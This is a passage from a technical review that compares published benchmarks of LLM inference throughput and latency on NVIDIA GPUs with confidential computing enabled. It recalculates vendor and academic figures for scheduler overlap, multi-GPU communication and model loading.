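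Reported time to first token also rose by 22% and 28%, but most of that time was probably spent in a queue. If the benchmark's times are in seconds, as labeled, Mistral's users waited 280 seconds for a first token without confidential mode and 341 seconds with it. Those waits make sense if the server was badly overloaded. Each request then spent 35 seconds generating at 28.5 tokens per second, or about 1,000 tokens. The test sent ten requests per second, so keeping up would have required about 10,000 tokens per second from a server that could produce 1,459. With such a backlog, any loss of throughput lengthens the queue, so the increase in time to first token is poor evidence about the speed of prefill.

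In a second test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress and averaged three trials. After the same conversion, the losses were 10 to 17%. With confidential mode on, Qwen reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests, while without it, throughput kept rising up to 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. A moderate loss of throughput can therefore cause a very large delay when the server is close to capacity.

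Park and Thans (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, saw the same amplification across AMD and Intel machines. The overhead in end-to-end latency was often twice that in offline throughput, because requests also had to queue. Throughput overhead was 1 to 13% for vLLM and 3 to 66% for SGLang. These are probably not percentages of the normal rate, since the study also reports a throughput overhead above 150% for one technique, and a loss can't exceed 100%. If Park and Thans also divided by the confidential rate, the largest loss is about 40% for SGLang and 12% for vLLM.

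### The wider range on Blackwell

| Model | Users at once | GPU and engine | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 64 | B200, SGLang, overlap off | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | B200, SGLang, overlap on | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Gemma 4 31B, long prompts | 8 | B300, vLLM | 272 | 242 | 11.0% | Verma and Drean |
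| Gemma 4 31B, short prompts | 8 | B300, vLLM | 569 | 444 | 22.0% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B | 128 | B300, vLLM | 2,357 | 2,022 | 14.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 128 | B300, vLLM | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | – | B300, vLLM | 5,282 | 3,981 | 24.6% | Yin and Wang |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | – | B300, vLLM | 5,583 | 4,040 | 27.6% | Yin and Wang |

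The measured loss varied even for one model on one type of chip. Yin and Wang report losses of 13%, 21.5%, 22% and 26% for Qwen3.6-27B in different test campaigns. The 13% figure covers a whole benchmark, including startup, while the 26% figure covers a warmed-up stretch in the middle. Their usual range of 13 to 28% for vLLM excludes some harder cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, ran 1.56 to 1.69 times slower on one GPU in confidential mode, a loss of 36 to 41%.

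Most of the people who ran these tests work for companies that sell confidential computing: Verma and Drean for Tinfoil, Asad and Grunseid for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala. Phala also employed most of the team behind the 2024 Hopper study. Another of the study's authors worked for io.net, a GPU rental company that gave the study a grant. Chrapek and colleagues are academics at ETH Zurich with some support from Intel, and Park and Thans worked with academics at Virginia Tech and MIT. Sellers have little reason to exaggerate losses, so the large losses on standard software are fairly credible. The near-zero losses on adapted software favor the sellers, and the academic studies do not confirm them.

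Few of the results have error bars. Yin and Wang's B300 figures are single runs, as are most of Verma and Drean's. Asad and Grunseid describe repeated runs only for their multi-GPU tests, in which single runs varied by about two percentage points. Their 1.7% loss on Nemotron would mean little alone, but they compared the two modes at three load levels with each of two CUDA graph settings, and all six comparisons showed losses of between 1.7% and 3.2%.

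### How a tiny readback delays a whole step

The scheduler is the part of an inference engine that chooses which requests join the next decode step and prepares their inputs. It runs on the CPU. Current engines do this work while the GPU is still computing the previous step, a technique that SGLang calls overlap scheduling and vLLM calls asynchronous scheduling. Without confidential mode, it works like this:

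1. The CPU launches a decode step, and the GPU starts computing.
2. The CPU asks for a copy of the tokens that the step will produce. The request returns at once, although the copy has to wait until the tokens exist.
3. The CPU prepares and queues the next step. The GPU will already hold the new tokens, so it can start that step without waiting for the CPU to read them.
4. The copy arrives in the background, and the CPU sends the tokens to the users.

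Verma and Drean explain that in confidential mode, the request for a copy in the second stage of this sequence can block the scheduler. When it does, the CPU waits for the GPU to finish its step, and the GPU then waits while the CPU prepares the next one.

Suppose the GPU needs *g* milliseconds for a step, the CPU needs *h* to prepare the next, and the readback takes *r*. With overlap, each step takes about as long as the larger of *g* and *h*. When the readback blocks the scheduler, the step takes

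*g* + *h* + *r*.

With invented values of 5, 2 and 0.04 ms, the step grows from 5 to 7.04 ms and throughput falls by 29%. The encrypted copy adds only 0.04 ms. Nearly all the rest of the increase is ordinary CPU work that the engine used to run in parallel with the accelerator's work.

The measurements by Asad and Grunseid fit this account. Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang lost 34.4% of its throughput with 16 users, 34.6% with 32 and 38.9% with 64. At 64 users, the time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms, an increase of 2.8 ms, whereas a small encrypted copy takes about 0.04 ms. GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%. A fixed delay would have reduced throughput by a smaller percentage as the load rose, but the percentage lost increased, perhaps because the scheduler has more to prepare when it serves more users.

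The idle GPU also drew less power in confidential mode, 543 watts instead of 687. But output fell by a larger proportion, so energy per token rose by about 29%, from 0.062 to 0.080 joules. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode does not increase energy use, but energy per token is a better measure than power.

SGLang turns overlap off in both modes for their other test model, Nemotron, because some of its layers carry a running state from one step to the next. With no overlap to lose, Nemotron took 0.33 to 0.36 ms longer per step in confidential mode at all three load levels, close to the fixed overhead that the simple *k*/*c* model assumes. Asad and Grunseid attribute this remaining overhead to a cryptographic setup time of about 11 µs, but that is only about one-thirtieth of the added time.

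The paper describes the contrast between 2% and 39% as the effect of one software setting on the same workload, but the models are very different. A Nemotron step takes about 22 ms with 64 users, four times as long as a Qwen3-8B step, so the full 2.8 ms delay would have lengthened it by only 13%. The setting probably matters most, but model size accounts for a good part of the contrast.

### Turning overlap off

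If confidential mode destroys the benefit of overlap, an operator can simply switch it off. In vLLM this takes one command-line flag. Yin and Wang tried it with Qwen3.6-27B and 128 simultaneous requests on a B300:

| vLLM scheduling | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (the default) | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| Overlap off | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1.2% |

The flag made the ordinary server 8% slower and the confidential server 16% faster. It recovered 554 of the 972 tokens per second that confidential mode had removed, or 57%.

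Confidential mode reduces throughput by 9% when each mode runs at its faster setting. An operator would get 4,522 tokens per second without confidential mode, by leaving overlap on, and 4,104 with it, using the better of the two settings. Yin and Wang conclude that the slowdown almost vanishes under the schedule in the bottom row, where the two figures differ by only about 1%. That is the wrong comparison for an operator, who would not use that schedule without confidential mode.

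The flag saves more time than a blocked readback would add. In confidential mode, the default schedule was about 4 ms per step slower than the plain sequential one. Yin and Wang suggest that vLLM still spends time setting up and coordinating parallel transfers, even though the transfers then run one after another. They had also tried five smaller changes, such as combining copies, reusing memory and recording larger CUDA graphs, but none shortened the step of about 31 ms by more than 1 ms. This is good evidence that the schedule caused the slowdown.

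The 57% may not be typical. In a later set of runs, apparently with the same model, the flag raised the confidential server's throughput with 128 requests from 3,629 to 3,856 tokens per second. The ordinary server reached 4,653, so the flag closed only 22% of the gap. With 512 requests, the flag had no benefit (5,004 tokens per second against 5,026). For a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it closed 24% of the gap, raising throughput from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, compared with 5,282 on the ordinary server. Yin and Wang report a recovery of about 80% for this model, apparently because they compared it with an ordinary server that also had overlap turned off.

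On the H200, overlap raised an ordinary server's throughput from 3,174 to 3,497 tokens per second. It made almost no difference in confidential mode, where the server produced 3,106 with overlap and 3,133 without it. With overlap on, which is the default, confidential mode reduced throughput by 11%, more than any of the losses in the 2024 study. Software may partly explain the larger loss, since the two early Hopper studies used vLLM 0.5.4 and 0.8.5. Those versions came out before overlap became the default, so the studies' ordinary-mode results would not have included this speedup.

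### Moving the readback to another thread

A better remedy keeps the overlap by moving the blocking readback to a separate worker thread, which waits for the encrypted copy while the scheduler prepares the next step. The copy takes as long as before, but it no longer holds up the GPU. NVIDIA lists this change among its adaptations of SGLang, along with a broader use of CUDA graphs during prefill.

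Asad and Grunseid report that the change cut SGLang's time per output token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 ms on a single GPU, which matched the ordinary server. They then tested the adapted engine with Qwen2.5-72B. With 1 to 32 users, the loss ranged from −0.2% to 0.6%, which is within the noise. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length with 32 users, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024.

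Asad and Grunseid summarize this as a fall from 35–39% to under 1%. That overstates the patch's effect, because the high figures come from an 8B model and the low ones from a 72B model, which would have lost less anyway. Asad and Grunseid give no unpatched result for the larger model. The drop from 8.68 to 5.63 ms is more direct evidence that the patch works. Verma and Drean also found that adapted versions of SGLang and TensorRT-LLM lost much less than vLLM. In the best case, inter-token latency rose by only about 1%.

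Yin and Wang wrote a similar patch for vLLM, about 30 lines long. Their paper states that it recovers up to 92% of the gap with 512 simultaneous requests, and a summary page from Phala repeats this as 92% "of lost performance". The paper's own measurements contradict the claim:

| Server with 512 simultaneous requests | Tokens/s |
|---|---|
| Confidential mode, default vLLM | 5,026 |
| Confidential mode, with the patch | 5,518 |
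| Ordinary mode, default vLLM | 6,020 |

The unpatched server was 994 tokens per second slower than the ordinary server, and the patch recovered 492 of those, or 49%. The 92% figure is the patched server's throughput as a share of the ordinary server's (5,518 divided by 6,020). That share was already 83% without the patch. A later post by Phala correctly describes the patched server as within 8.3% of the ordinary one. With 128 requests, the patch closed 31% of the gap and left throughput 15% below the ordinary server's.

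Yin and Wang label the B300 result provisional because they had to return the hardware before they could repeat the runs. When they tried the same idea on an H200, it raised confidential throughput by 6 to 7% at loads from 64 to 512 requests. They expect that closing the rest of the gap would take CUDA graphs that cover several decode steps, or TDISP. Tinfoil is also working on vLLM, and Verma and Drean report that early changes cut Gemma's overhead by 40% in some experiments.

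An adapted engine can reduce the performance loss on one GPU to about 1%, but there is no equally good result for vLLM. A single figure may therefore not hold for a whole fleet, because a cloud provider's customers choose their own software.

### Why faster GPUs lose a larger share

As the *k*/*c* relation implies, a faster GPU loses a larger share of its speed in confidential mode, because the CPU's scheduling work and the encrypted copy take as long as before. vLLM's *GPT-OSS Performance Optimizations on NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a related problem without confidential mode. The CPU often cannot supply Blackwell GPUs with work quickly enough, so vLLM's developers added asynchronous scheduling to hide the delay. The newest chips thus depend most on asynchronous scheduling, which confidential mode disrupts.

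Yin and Wang support this argument with measured losses of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. But the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM, so the difference may not be due to the chip alone. Their H200 results allow a rough check of how much the B300's speed contributed. Without confidential mode, the B300 served Qwen3.6-27B 29% faster than the H200 did. Confidential mode made each step on the H200 12.6% longer. Adding the same number of milliseconds on the B300 would have made its steps about 16% longer, but they became 27% longer, so confidential mode must have added more time per step there. Slower kernel launches on Blackwell may be one cause, and the wasted work in vLLM's default schedule is probably another.

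In the 2024 tests, the H100 and H200 ran Llama 3.1 8B at almost the same speed with one user and confidential mode off, at 132.4 and 132.8 tokens per second. Confidential mode added 0.73 ms per token on the H200 and 0.55 ms on the H100, so a larger loss doesn't always come from a faster chip. The two GPUs were in different host machines, which may explain the difference.

### Low load and speculative decoding

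Decode steps are also short when a GPU has little work, as Verma and Drean's results for Gemma 4 31B show. With eight users, short prompts and short answers, the server lost 22% of its throughput. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 512, it lost 11%. These losses work out to a delay of about 4.0 ms per round of eight tokens in the first case and 3.6 ms in the second. The percentage loss halved mainly because the ordinary time per round doubled from 14 to 29 ms.

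Park and Thans found that chunked prefill increased the overhead of confidential mode. Many engines use this technique to split a long prompt into chunks so that it doesn't hold up other users' answers, but each chunk needs another round of encrypted communication.

Tests that measure throughput at a fixed request rate can also understate the loss when the load is light. Yin and Wang sent 1.19 requests per second to GPT-OSS-120B on a B300, and confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.1%, from 1,193 to 1,180 tokens per second. The server had spare capacity, so the result does not show how much throughput a fully used GPU would lose. Confidential computing does not always increase latency under a light load, since the adapted SGLang showed no measurable loss even with a single user.

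Confidential mode slows speculative decoding more. In speculative decoding, a small model, or an extra part of the main model, predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model then checks them all in one pass, which speeds up generation. According to Verma and Drean, the technique adds exchanges between CPU and GPU for every token. On one Blackwell GPU, it raised the overhead of confidential mode from 21–26% to about 70%. If that figure is an increase in latency, like most of their decode results, it corresponds to a throughput loss of about 41%.

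Yin and Wang found an even larger loss with GLM-4.7-Flash, which predicts several tokens at a time by a similar method. Confidential mode slowed it by a factor of 1.30 to 2.42 depending on the load, a throughput loss of 23 to 59%. The loss was largest with heavy speculative decoding and a single user. Neither team reports testing speculative decoding with a worker-thread readback, so it is unclear how much of this loss better software could recover.

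## Paired tests of inference split across several accelerators

When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs sharing it exchange data over NVLink, which confidential mode encrypts on Blackwell. Kernel launches also take about twice as long in a multi-GPU confidential machine as in a single-GPU one. Even so, two of the three teams that tested such models in 2026 mostly measured losses below 8%. The third measured throughput losses of between a quarter and a half, and sometimes more.

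All three used Blackwell servers with Intel TDX and the same driver version, 595.71.05. Such tests became possible only recently. In its *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, NVIDIA (2025) still limited Blackwell to one GPU per confidential virtual machine. Each team served a different mixture-of-experts model:

- NVIDIA served Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, on a B300 server. The engine was SGLang with two patches for confidential mode, and answers were 1,024 tokens long.
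- Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, which uses 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token, on eight B200s. They also used a patched SGLang. In their load test, prompts had 1,024 tokens and answers had 2,048.
- Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6, the largest of the three models, on eight B300s. They used vLLM 0.21.0 without patches and made one run per setting.

The table gives the throughput loss at each load.

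| Users at once | Qwen3.5, 1,024-token prompts | Qwen3.5, 8,192-token prompts | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | −2.4% | 48% or 54% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% | – | 48% or 57% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% | −0.4% | – |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 37% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 30% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% | 5.4% | – |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 32% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% | – | – |

Kimi has two figures at low load because Verma and Drean published two sets of results that differ by 6 to 9 points. Its losses at 16 and 32 users were measured with long prompts, so prompt length may explain part of the improvement at higher load.

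### NVIDIA's 98%

Across its 14 settings, NVIDIA measured an average of 96.1% of normal performance and a low of 92.5%. Only two settings reached the 98% in its headline claim: 4 users with short prompts and 32 users with long ones. In the body of the post, NVIDIA more cautiously writes "up to 98%", although the best setting kept 99%.

NVIDIA also announces results for time to first token, but its table has only throughput and time per output token. The missing figures would show how much confidential mode slows prefill. Some indirect evidence suggests that slower prefill had little effect on throughput. A request takes the time to first token plus the time for all later tokens, so a large rise in time to first token would have cut throughput by more than the change in time per output token. With long prompts, the two published changes never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points. Time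 to first token either rose by a similar percentage or took up too little of each request to matter for throughput, though users could still notice the increase.

NVIDIA does not state how many GPUs served the model, how it split the model among them, or how many times it repeated each run. The model's weights take up about 400 GB at 8 bits each, more than one B300 can hold, so NVIDIA must have used at least two GPUs.

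NVIDIA also left SGLang's symmetric-memory option off in the baseline, without explaining why. Symmetric memory gives each GPU a matching buffer that the others can address directly. According to NVIDIA's description of version 2.28 of NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs, programs need such buffers to use the switches' multicast hardware from inside a kernel. On Blackwell, this hardware can't be used in confidential mode. The ordinary server may therefore have run without a speedup that only it could use. If so, the loss against the best ordinary setup would be larger than the loss in the table.

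### Patched and unpatched engines

The engine is the most likely reason Kimi lost so much more. The chip and the load can't explain the gap, because NVIDIA also used B300s and measured a loss of 7.5% or less at 128 users, against 32% for Kimi. Model size doesn't explain it either, since larger models usually lose less. Verma and Drean also compared engines on Kimi, and they report that adapted engines can keep the overhead low even for larger models.

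The way losses changed with load also suggests a software cause. Kimi's loss shrank as load rose, as the *k*/*c* relation predicts when each decode step has a large fixed delay. On unpatched vLLM, that delay includes the blocking readback. The patched engines moved the readback off the scheduler's path, and with 1,024-token prompts their losses were smallest at low load, with no measurable loss for MiniMax at one or eight users.

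Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax only on the patched engine, so their results show the overhead that remains after the patches but not how much the patches reduced it. A fully controlled comparison would run one large model on one engine with and without the patches.

### Short answers lose more

Asad and Grunseid ran one setting (32 users, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048) five times in each mode, then repeated all the runs in a second session. The median losses in the two sessions were 3.6% and 2.8%, which they round to 3%. All their other eight-GPU results for MiniMax are single runs, with noise of about two percentage points. The same setting also appears twice among those single runs, with losses of 4.8% and 1.1%.

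The loss depended heavily on the length of the answers. The last column below is not in the paper but is calculated from its throughput figures. The calculation assumes that the server always has 32 requests in progress, so a request with an answer of *L* tokens takes 32 × *L* / throughput seconds.

| Answer length (tokens) | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Loss | Extra time per request |
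|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048 (first repeated session) | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.95 s |

Confidential mode added between 0.8 and 1 second to each request, whether the whole request took 5 seconds or 25. The delay therefore seems to be mostly fixed per request, and generating more tokens adds little to it. Asad and Grunseid report that the loss falls to about 1% for the longest answers, but that figure comes from the lower of the two single runs. In their repeated runs, the loss fell from 14% to about 3%.

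Answer length also accounts for most of the apparent gap between Asad and Grunseid's headline loss of 3% and NVIDIA's losses of around 6%. With 32 users, 1,024-token prompts and 1,024-token answers, NVIDIA measured a loss of 6.3%, while Asad and Grunseid measured 5.2% in one run and 7.0% in another. The two teams used different models and chips, so their agreement makes 5 to 7% a fairly reliable estimate for a patched SGLang server under that workload.

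The paper attributes the delay to the all-reduces during prefill, which carry encrypted results for the whole prompt at once, but the size of the delay makes this explanation doubtful. Decoding usually pauses while the server processes a new prompt, so during one request a user waits through about 32 prompts, their own and those of 31 others. The extra 0.8 to 1 second is therefore roughly 25 to 30 ms per prompt.

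Encryption should add much less. Suppose a model has 60 layers and 4,096 two-byte values per token, which are typical round figures. A 1,024-token prompt sends about 8 MB through each of 120 all-reduces, or about 1 GB in total. At the all-reduce speeds that Asad and Grunseid measured on four B200s, these transfers take 5.4 ms without confidential mode and 6.5 ms with it, a difference of about 1 ms.

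With prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024, the extra time was about 0.55 seconds per request, slightly less than with prompts a quarter as long. If encrypted traffic were the cause, the extra time should also have increased with prompt length.

Kernel launches could explain more of the delay. In an eight-GPU confidential machine, each launch takes about 27 µs longer than normal, so a thousand launches per prompt would add 27 ms. Prefill is harder than decode to record in a single CUDA graph, and the default settings split its graph into pieces. No team has counted the launches in prefill on this setup, so this explanation is also unproven.

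Asad and Grunseid also cite GPU utilization as evidence that encryption caused the slowdown. When the patched confidential server was slower, its GPUs showed higher utilization than the ordinary server's, and they interpret the difference as time spent encrypting. But the usual utilization figure counts any time in which a kernel is running, even if the kernel is waiting for data from another GPU, so the higher utilization could reflect either encryption or waiting.

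A delay for each new prompt would also explain why MiniMax's loss rose with load. With more users, more new prompts interrupt each answer. At 128 users, confidential mode added about 2.5 seconds to requests that normally took 43 seconds. With one user, no other prompts interrupt the answer, and a 30 ms delay would be negligible in a 12-second request.

### Splitting a model more widely

Under tensor parallelism, every GPU takes part in every all-reduce, so splitting a model across more GPUs means more data to exchange and more GPUs to wait for. Verma and Drean compared four-way and eight-way splits of Kimi on the same B300 server.

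| Users at once | Throughput kept, 4 GPUs | Throughput kept, 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 46% |
| 4 | 64% | 43% |
| 128 | 73% | 68% |

At low load the difference is 13 to 21 points, too large to be ordinary noise even in single runs. At full load it shrinks to 5 points, and an operator would need 37% more accelerators with the four-way split, or 47% more with the eight-way split, to make up for the loss.

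Where fast responses matter, Verma and Drean recommend running several copies of a model, each split across a few GPUs, over one copy split across many. Their percentages alone aren't enough to choose between the two, because each compares a split only with the same split outside confidential mode. For a single user, four GPUs keep 59% of their ordinary speed in confidential mode and eight keep 46%, so eight are still faster if they are more than 1.28 times as fast as four without it (0.59 divided by 0.46). With four users, the threshold is about 1.5 times. Verma and Drean do not give the absolute speeds.

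The MiniMax results are weaker evidence that the number of GPUs affects the loss. On four GPUs, the five-run median loss was 1.5% (from 2,458 to 2,420 tokens per second), about half the loss on eight. Asad and Grunseid explain that a split across fewer GPUs moves less encrypted traffic. However, the difference between the splits is either under or only slightly over two percentage points, depending on the session, and the runs in each mode varied by up to 2%. With 256-token answers, where encrypted prefill traffic should matter most, halving the number of GPUs made no visible difference, as the loss was 15% on four and 14.4% on eight.

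The choice between four and eight GPUs affects efficiency mainly for reasons unrelated to confidential mode. Four GPUs delivered about 94% of the throughput of eight, so each GPU produced nearly twice as much. Avoiding an unnecessarily wide split therefore saves almost half the hardware, while the lower confidential overhead saves only a percentage point or two.

Verma and Drean attribute the effect of width to a fixed delay of 10 to 15 µs in each exchange between GPUs. They expect this delay to be hard to remove in software. A 60-layer model needs 120 all-reduces per decode step, so the delays would add 1.2 to 1.8 ms. With one user and confidential mode off, MiniMax took 5.8 ms per step. If its depth is similar, the added delay should have cut throughput by 17 to 24%, but Asad and Grunseid measured no loss.

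Their server used SGLang's own all-reduce instead of NCCL and replayed the decode step with CUDA graphs. Perhaps most of the 10 to 15 µs arises when the CPU starts an exchange. If so, a CUDA graph could avoid it, and Kimi's large losses at low load may also depend more on the engine than on the links.

### Long prompts

Asad and Grunseid ran two more tests with prompts of about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, 32 users and 256-token answers. The first served MiniMax on four GPUs, with pairs of GPUs splitting each attention layer (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another). The second served Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs. Each GPU held complete attention layers and handled its own requests, while the experts were spread across all eight. The extra times are again calculated from the throughput figures.

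| Prompt length (tokens) | MiniMax, tensor parallelism: loss | Extra time per request | Qwen3.5, no tensor parallelism: loss | Extra time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

Under tensor parallelism, the delay roughly quadrupled as prompts became eight times as long. Each all-reduce in prefill carries values for every token it processes, so longer prompts require encrypting more data. The percentage rises more slowly because the computation grows too. With answers fixed at 256 tokens, prefill also takes up more of each request, so the overall loss moves toward the loss in prefill alone.

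Without tensor parallelism, attention needs no all-reduce, and the added time showed no upward trend as prompts got longer. Requests took 9.5 seconds with the shortest prompts and 42 seconds with the longest, so a delay of about a second became a much smaller share of the total. The GPUs still had to send tokens to the experts over encrypted links, and that traffic also grows with the prompt. Since the delay did not grow, the traffic was probably either small or overlapped with computation.

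The two tests differed in model, number format and number of GPUs as well as in the method of splitting, although Asad and Grunseid state that only the method differed. Qwen3.5 uses almost three times as many parameters per token as MiniMax, so any delay would be a smaller share of its longer computation. They also describe expert parallelism, data parallelism and pipeline parallelism (giving each GPU a consecutive block of layers) as having essentially no overhead in confidential mode. The 11.1% loss with the shortest prompts contradicts this for expert and data parallelism, and they report no test of pipeline parallelism.

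Another test casts doubt on the trend under tensor parallelism. MiniMax had no measurable loss with an eight-way split, prompts of about 32,000 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 16 users. The loss would have been about 5% if each long prompt had caused the same delay as in the four-GPU test. The eight-way test used SGLang's recommended settings, whereas the two tests in the table turned off overlap scheduling and the CUDA graphs for prefill. Some of the growth with prompt length may therefore come from launching prefill kernels one at a time.

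NVIDIA's results for Qwen3.5 also suggest that settings and answer length matter. With 32 users and 8,192-token prompts, NVIDIA measured a 1.0% loss, while Asad and Grunseid measured an 8.3% loss on the same model at about the same prompt length. The answers in NVIDIA's test were four times as long, and its patched version of SGLang used CUDA graphs for prefill. NVIDIA's measured losses were generally lower with long prompts than with short ones, as in the test without tensor parallelism.

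### Adding inside the switch

Ordinary Blackwell servers can use their NVSwitches to speed up an all-reduce. Each GPU sends its partial results to the switch once, and the switch adds them and sends the sum to every GPU. NVIDIA calls this feature NVLink SHARP. It depends on multicast, which sends one message to many GPUs at once. Verma and Drean explain that NVLink SHARP saves bandwidth and leaves the GPUs' cores free for other work.

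In Blackwell's confidential mode, the switch lies outside the trusted boundary and receives only encrypted data, so it cannot add up the GPUs' partial results. The GPUs need another method, such as the common ring. NVIDIA's account of MultiShot, an all-reduce algorithm for TensorRT-LLM, describes how a ring passes partial results around a circle of *N* GPUs in 2*N* − 2 steps, which is 6 steps for four GPUs and 14 for eight. MultiShot uses multicast to finish in two steps for any number of GPUs, which makes it up to three times as fast. Losing multicast should therefore slow inference most when it is split across many GPUs, although engines can also use methods with fewer steps than a ring.

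FlashInfer has a kernel that combines an all-reduce with the following normalization step, which saves time even without multicast. Because the kernel requested multicast memory, confidential mode disabled the whole kernel, and SGLang fell back to slower separate operations. NVIDIA's patch gives the kernel ordinary shared GPU memory instead. Asad and Grunseid used the same change for MiniMax and report that the all-reduce algorithm was otherwise the same in both modes, so multicast can explain little of MiniMax's loss.

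The loss of multicast may explain more of Kimi's slowdown, but none of the three teams isolated its effect, which they could have done by running an ordinary server with multicast turned off. Expert parallelism benefits less from multicast because it sends different tokens to different GPUs and doesn't need the switch to compute sums.

Verma and Drean report that Hopper avoids this problem because its Protected PCIe mode puts the switches inside the trusted boundary, where they receive plaintext values and can still add them. They give this as one reason that unpatched vLLM loses less performance on Hopper than on Blackwell. They put the loss at about 14% under full load on Hopper, against 25 to 30% on Blackwell.

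NVIDIA's documentation complicates this explanation. Its 2025 release notes list the calls that create and use multicast objects as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode, and NVIDIA (2025) states in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* that these calls return an error. Hopper's design lets the switch do the addition, but the software of that time apparently did not let applications set this up. Verma and Drean used a later driver, which may have removed the restriction. They do not report a direct test of multicast on either generation, and Hopper's faster kernel launches could account for much of the difference.

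Protected PCIe supports only NCCL for communication between GPUs and doesn't allow CUDA programs to share GPU memory handles between processes, which SGLang's own all-reduce requires. NCCL 2.26.2 slowed some applications in this mode by up to 10%, and NVIDIA fixed the problem in the next release.

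## Tests that load, swap or spill data to host memory

In most of the inference tests so far, the model's weights and working data stayed in GPU memory, and only small messages crossed the link to the CPU. Some workloads send gigabytes across that link, and confidential mode can slow these far more. Published results range from losses of less than 8% to slowdowns of more than 100,000 times, but the largest slowdowns come from techniques that serving engines mostly avoid.

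### Swapping models on one GPU

A provider with many rarely used models may run them on a shared GPU, loading each one when requests for it arrive. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The GPU could serve only one model at a time. Simulated requests arrived for 20 minutes at irregular intervals, in bursts, or in a gradual rise and fall. The server grouped each model's requests into batches.

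Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, which means the mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. Some summaries give the loss as 45 to 70% because they use the confidential-mode rate as the baseline. With a 40-second limit, the server answered about 50% of requests in time with confidential mode on and 70% with it off. With an 80-second limit, both figures exceeded 90%.

The time spent loading models accounts for the difference in throughput between the two modes. Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests at the same rate in both. Without confidential mode, the GPU spent about 50% more of its time on inference, which roughly matches the throughput difference. Even then, inference took up less than half of the GPU's time, and loading took up most of the rest.

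The test forces more swapping than these three models require. Their weights total 60 GB and the H100 has 80 GB, so an operator could keep all three loaded by accepting smaller batches. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues were considering jobs that can wait for minutes or hours, such as processing invoices. A busy service can avoid swapping by giving each popular model its own GPUs. Wang and colleagues left swapping out of their H100 test, so the losses of 10 to 17% they measured are a better guide for such a service.

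### Loading one large model

Every server has to load its model at least once. Yin and Wang timed the loading of GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights take up 59 GiB (63 GB), with confidential mode on throughout.

| Loading method | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287.1 s | 287.4 s |
| Default loader with 8 threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36.3 s | 36.8 s |
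| Pool of 8 CUDA contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s |
| Pool created in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

The last two methods spread the copies over several contexts, because copies within one context cannot overlap. Creating and destroying contexts takes several seconds, so the fastest version creates them before loading starts and removes them afterward. A simpler version that opened a new context for each of the model's 15 files took 254 seconds.

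With confidential mode on, a better loader cut model loading time from 287 to 8.4 seconds. Yin and Wang wrongly describe this speedup as a "34x model-load slowdown" that their model of the confidential link explains. They give no loading time with the mode off, so the slowdown it causes can't be calculated from the table.

Slow encrypted copying can explain only about 4.5 of the 287 seconds. Copying 63 GB takes 5.6 seconds at the 11.3 GB/s measured for one context on the B300, against 1.1 seconds at the ordinary speed. Using eight threads saved 230 seconds, even though threads in one program normally share a context and so gain no copy bandwidth. The default loader therefore probably spends most of its time reading and parsing files. Confidential computing may slow some of that work too, because disk traffic also passes through staging memory, but measuring the effect would require a test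 with the mode off.

An ordinary server would need at least 1.1 seconds for the copy alone. With the best loader, confidential mode therefore accounts for at most about 7 seconds of the 8.4-second load, not counting the time spent preparing contexts. Yin and Wang write that this loader approaches the highest bandwidth they measured with several processes. But it averages 7.6 GB/s and that maximum was 34 GB/s, so there may be room for further improvement.

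NVIDIA's deployment guide *gpt oss 120b* has the closest published time for an ordinary server. It allows 15 to 30 minutes to load the same model, depending on storage speed. The guide covers a different engine and isn't a usable baseline, but it suggests that storage speed can affect loading time more than encryption does.

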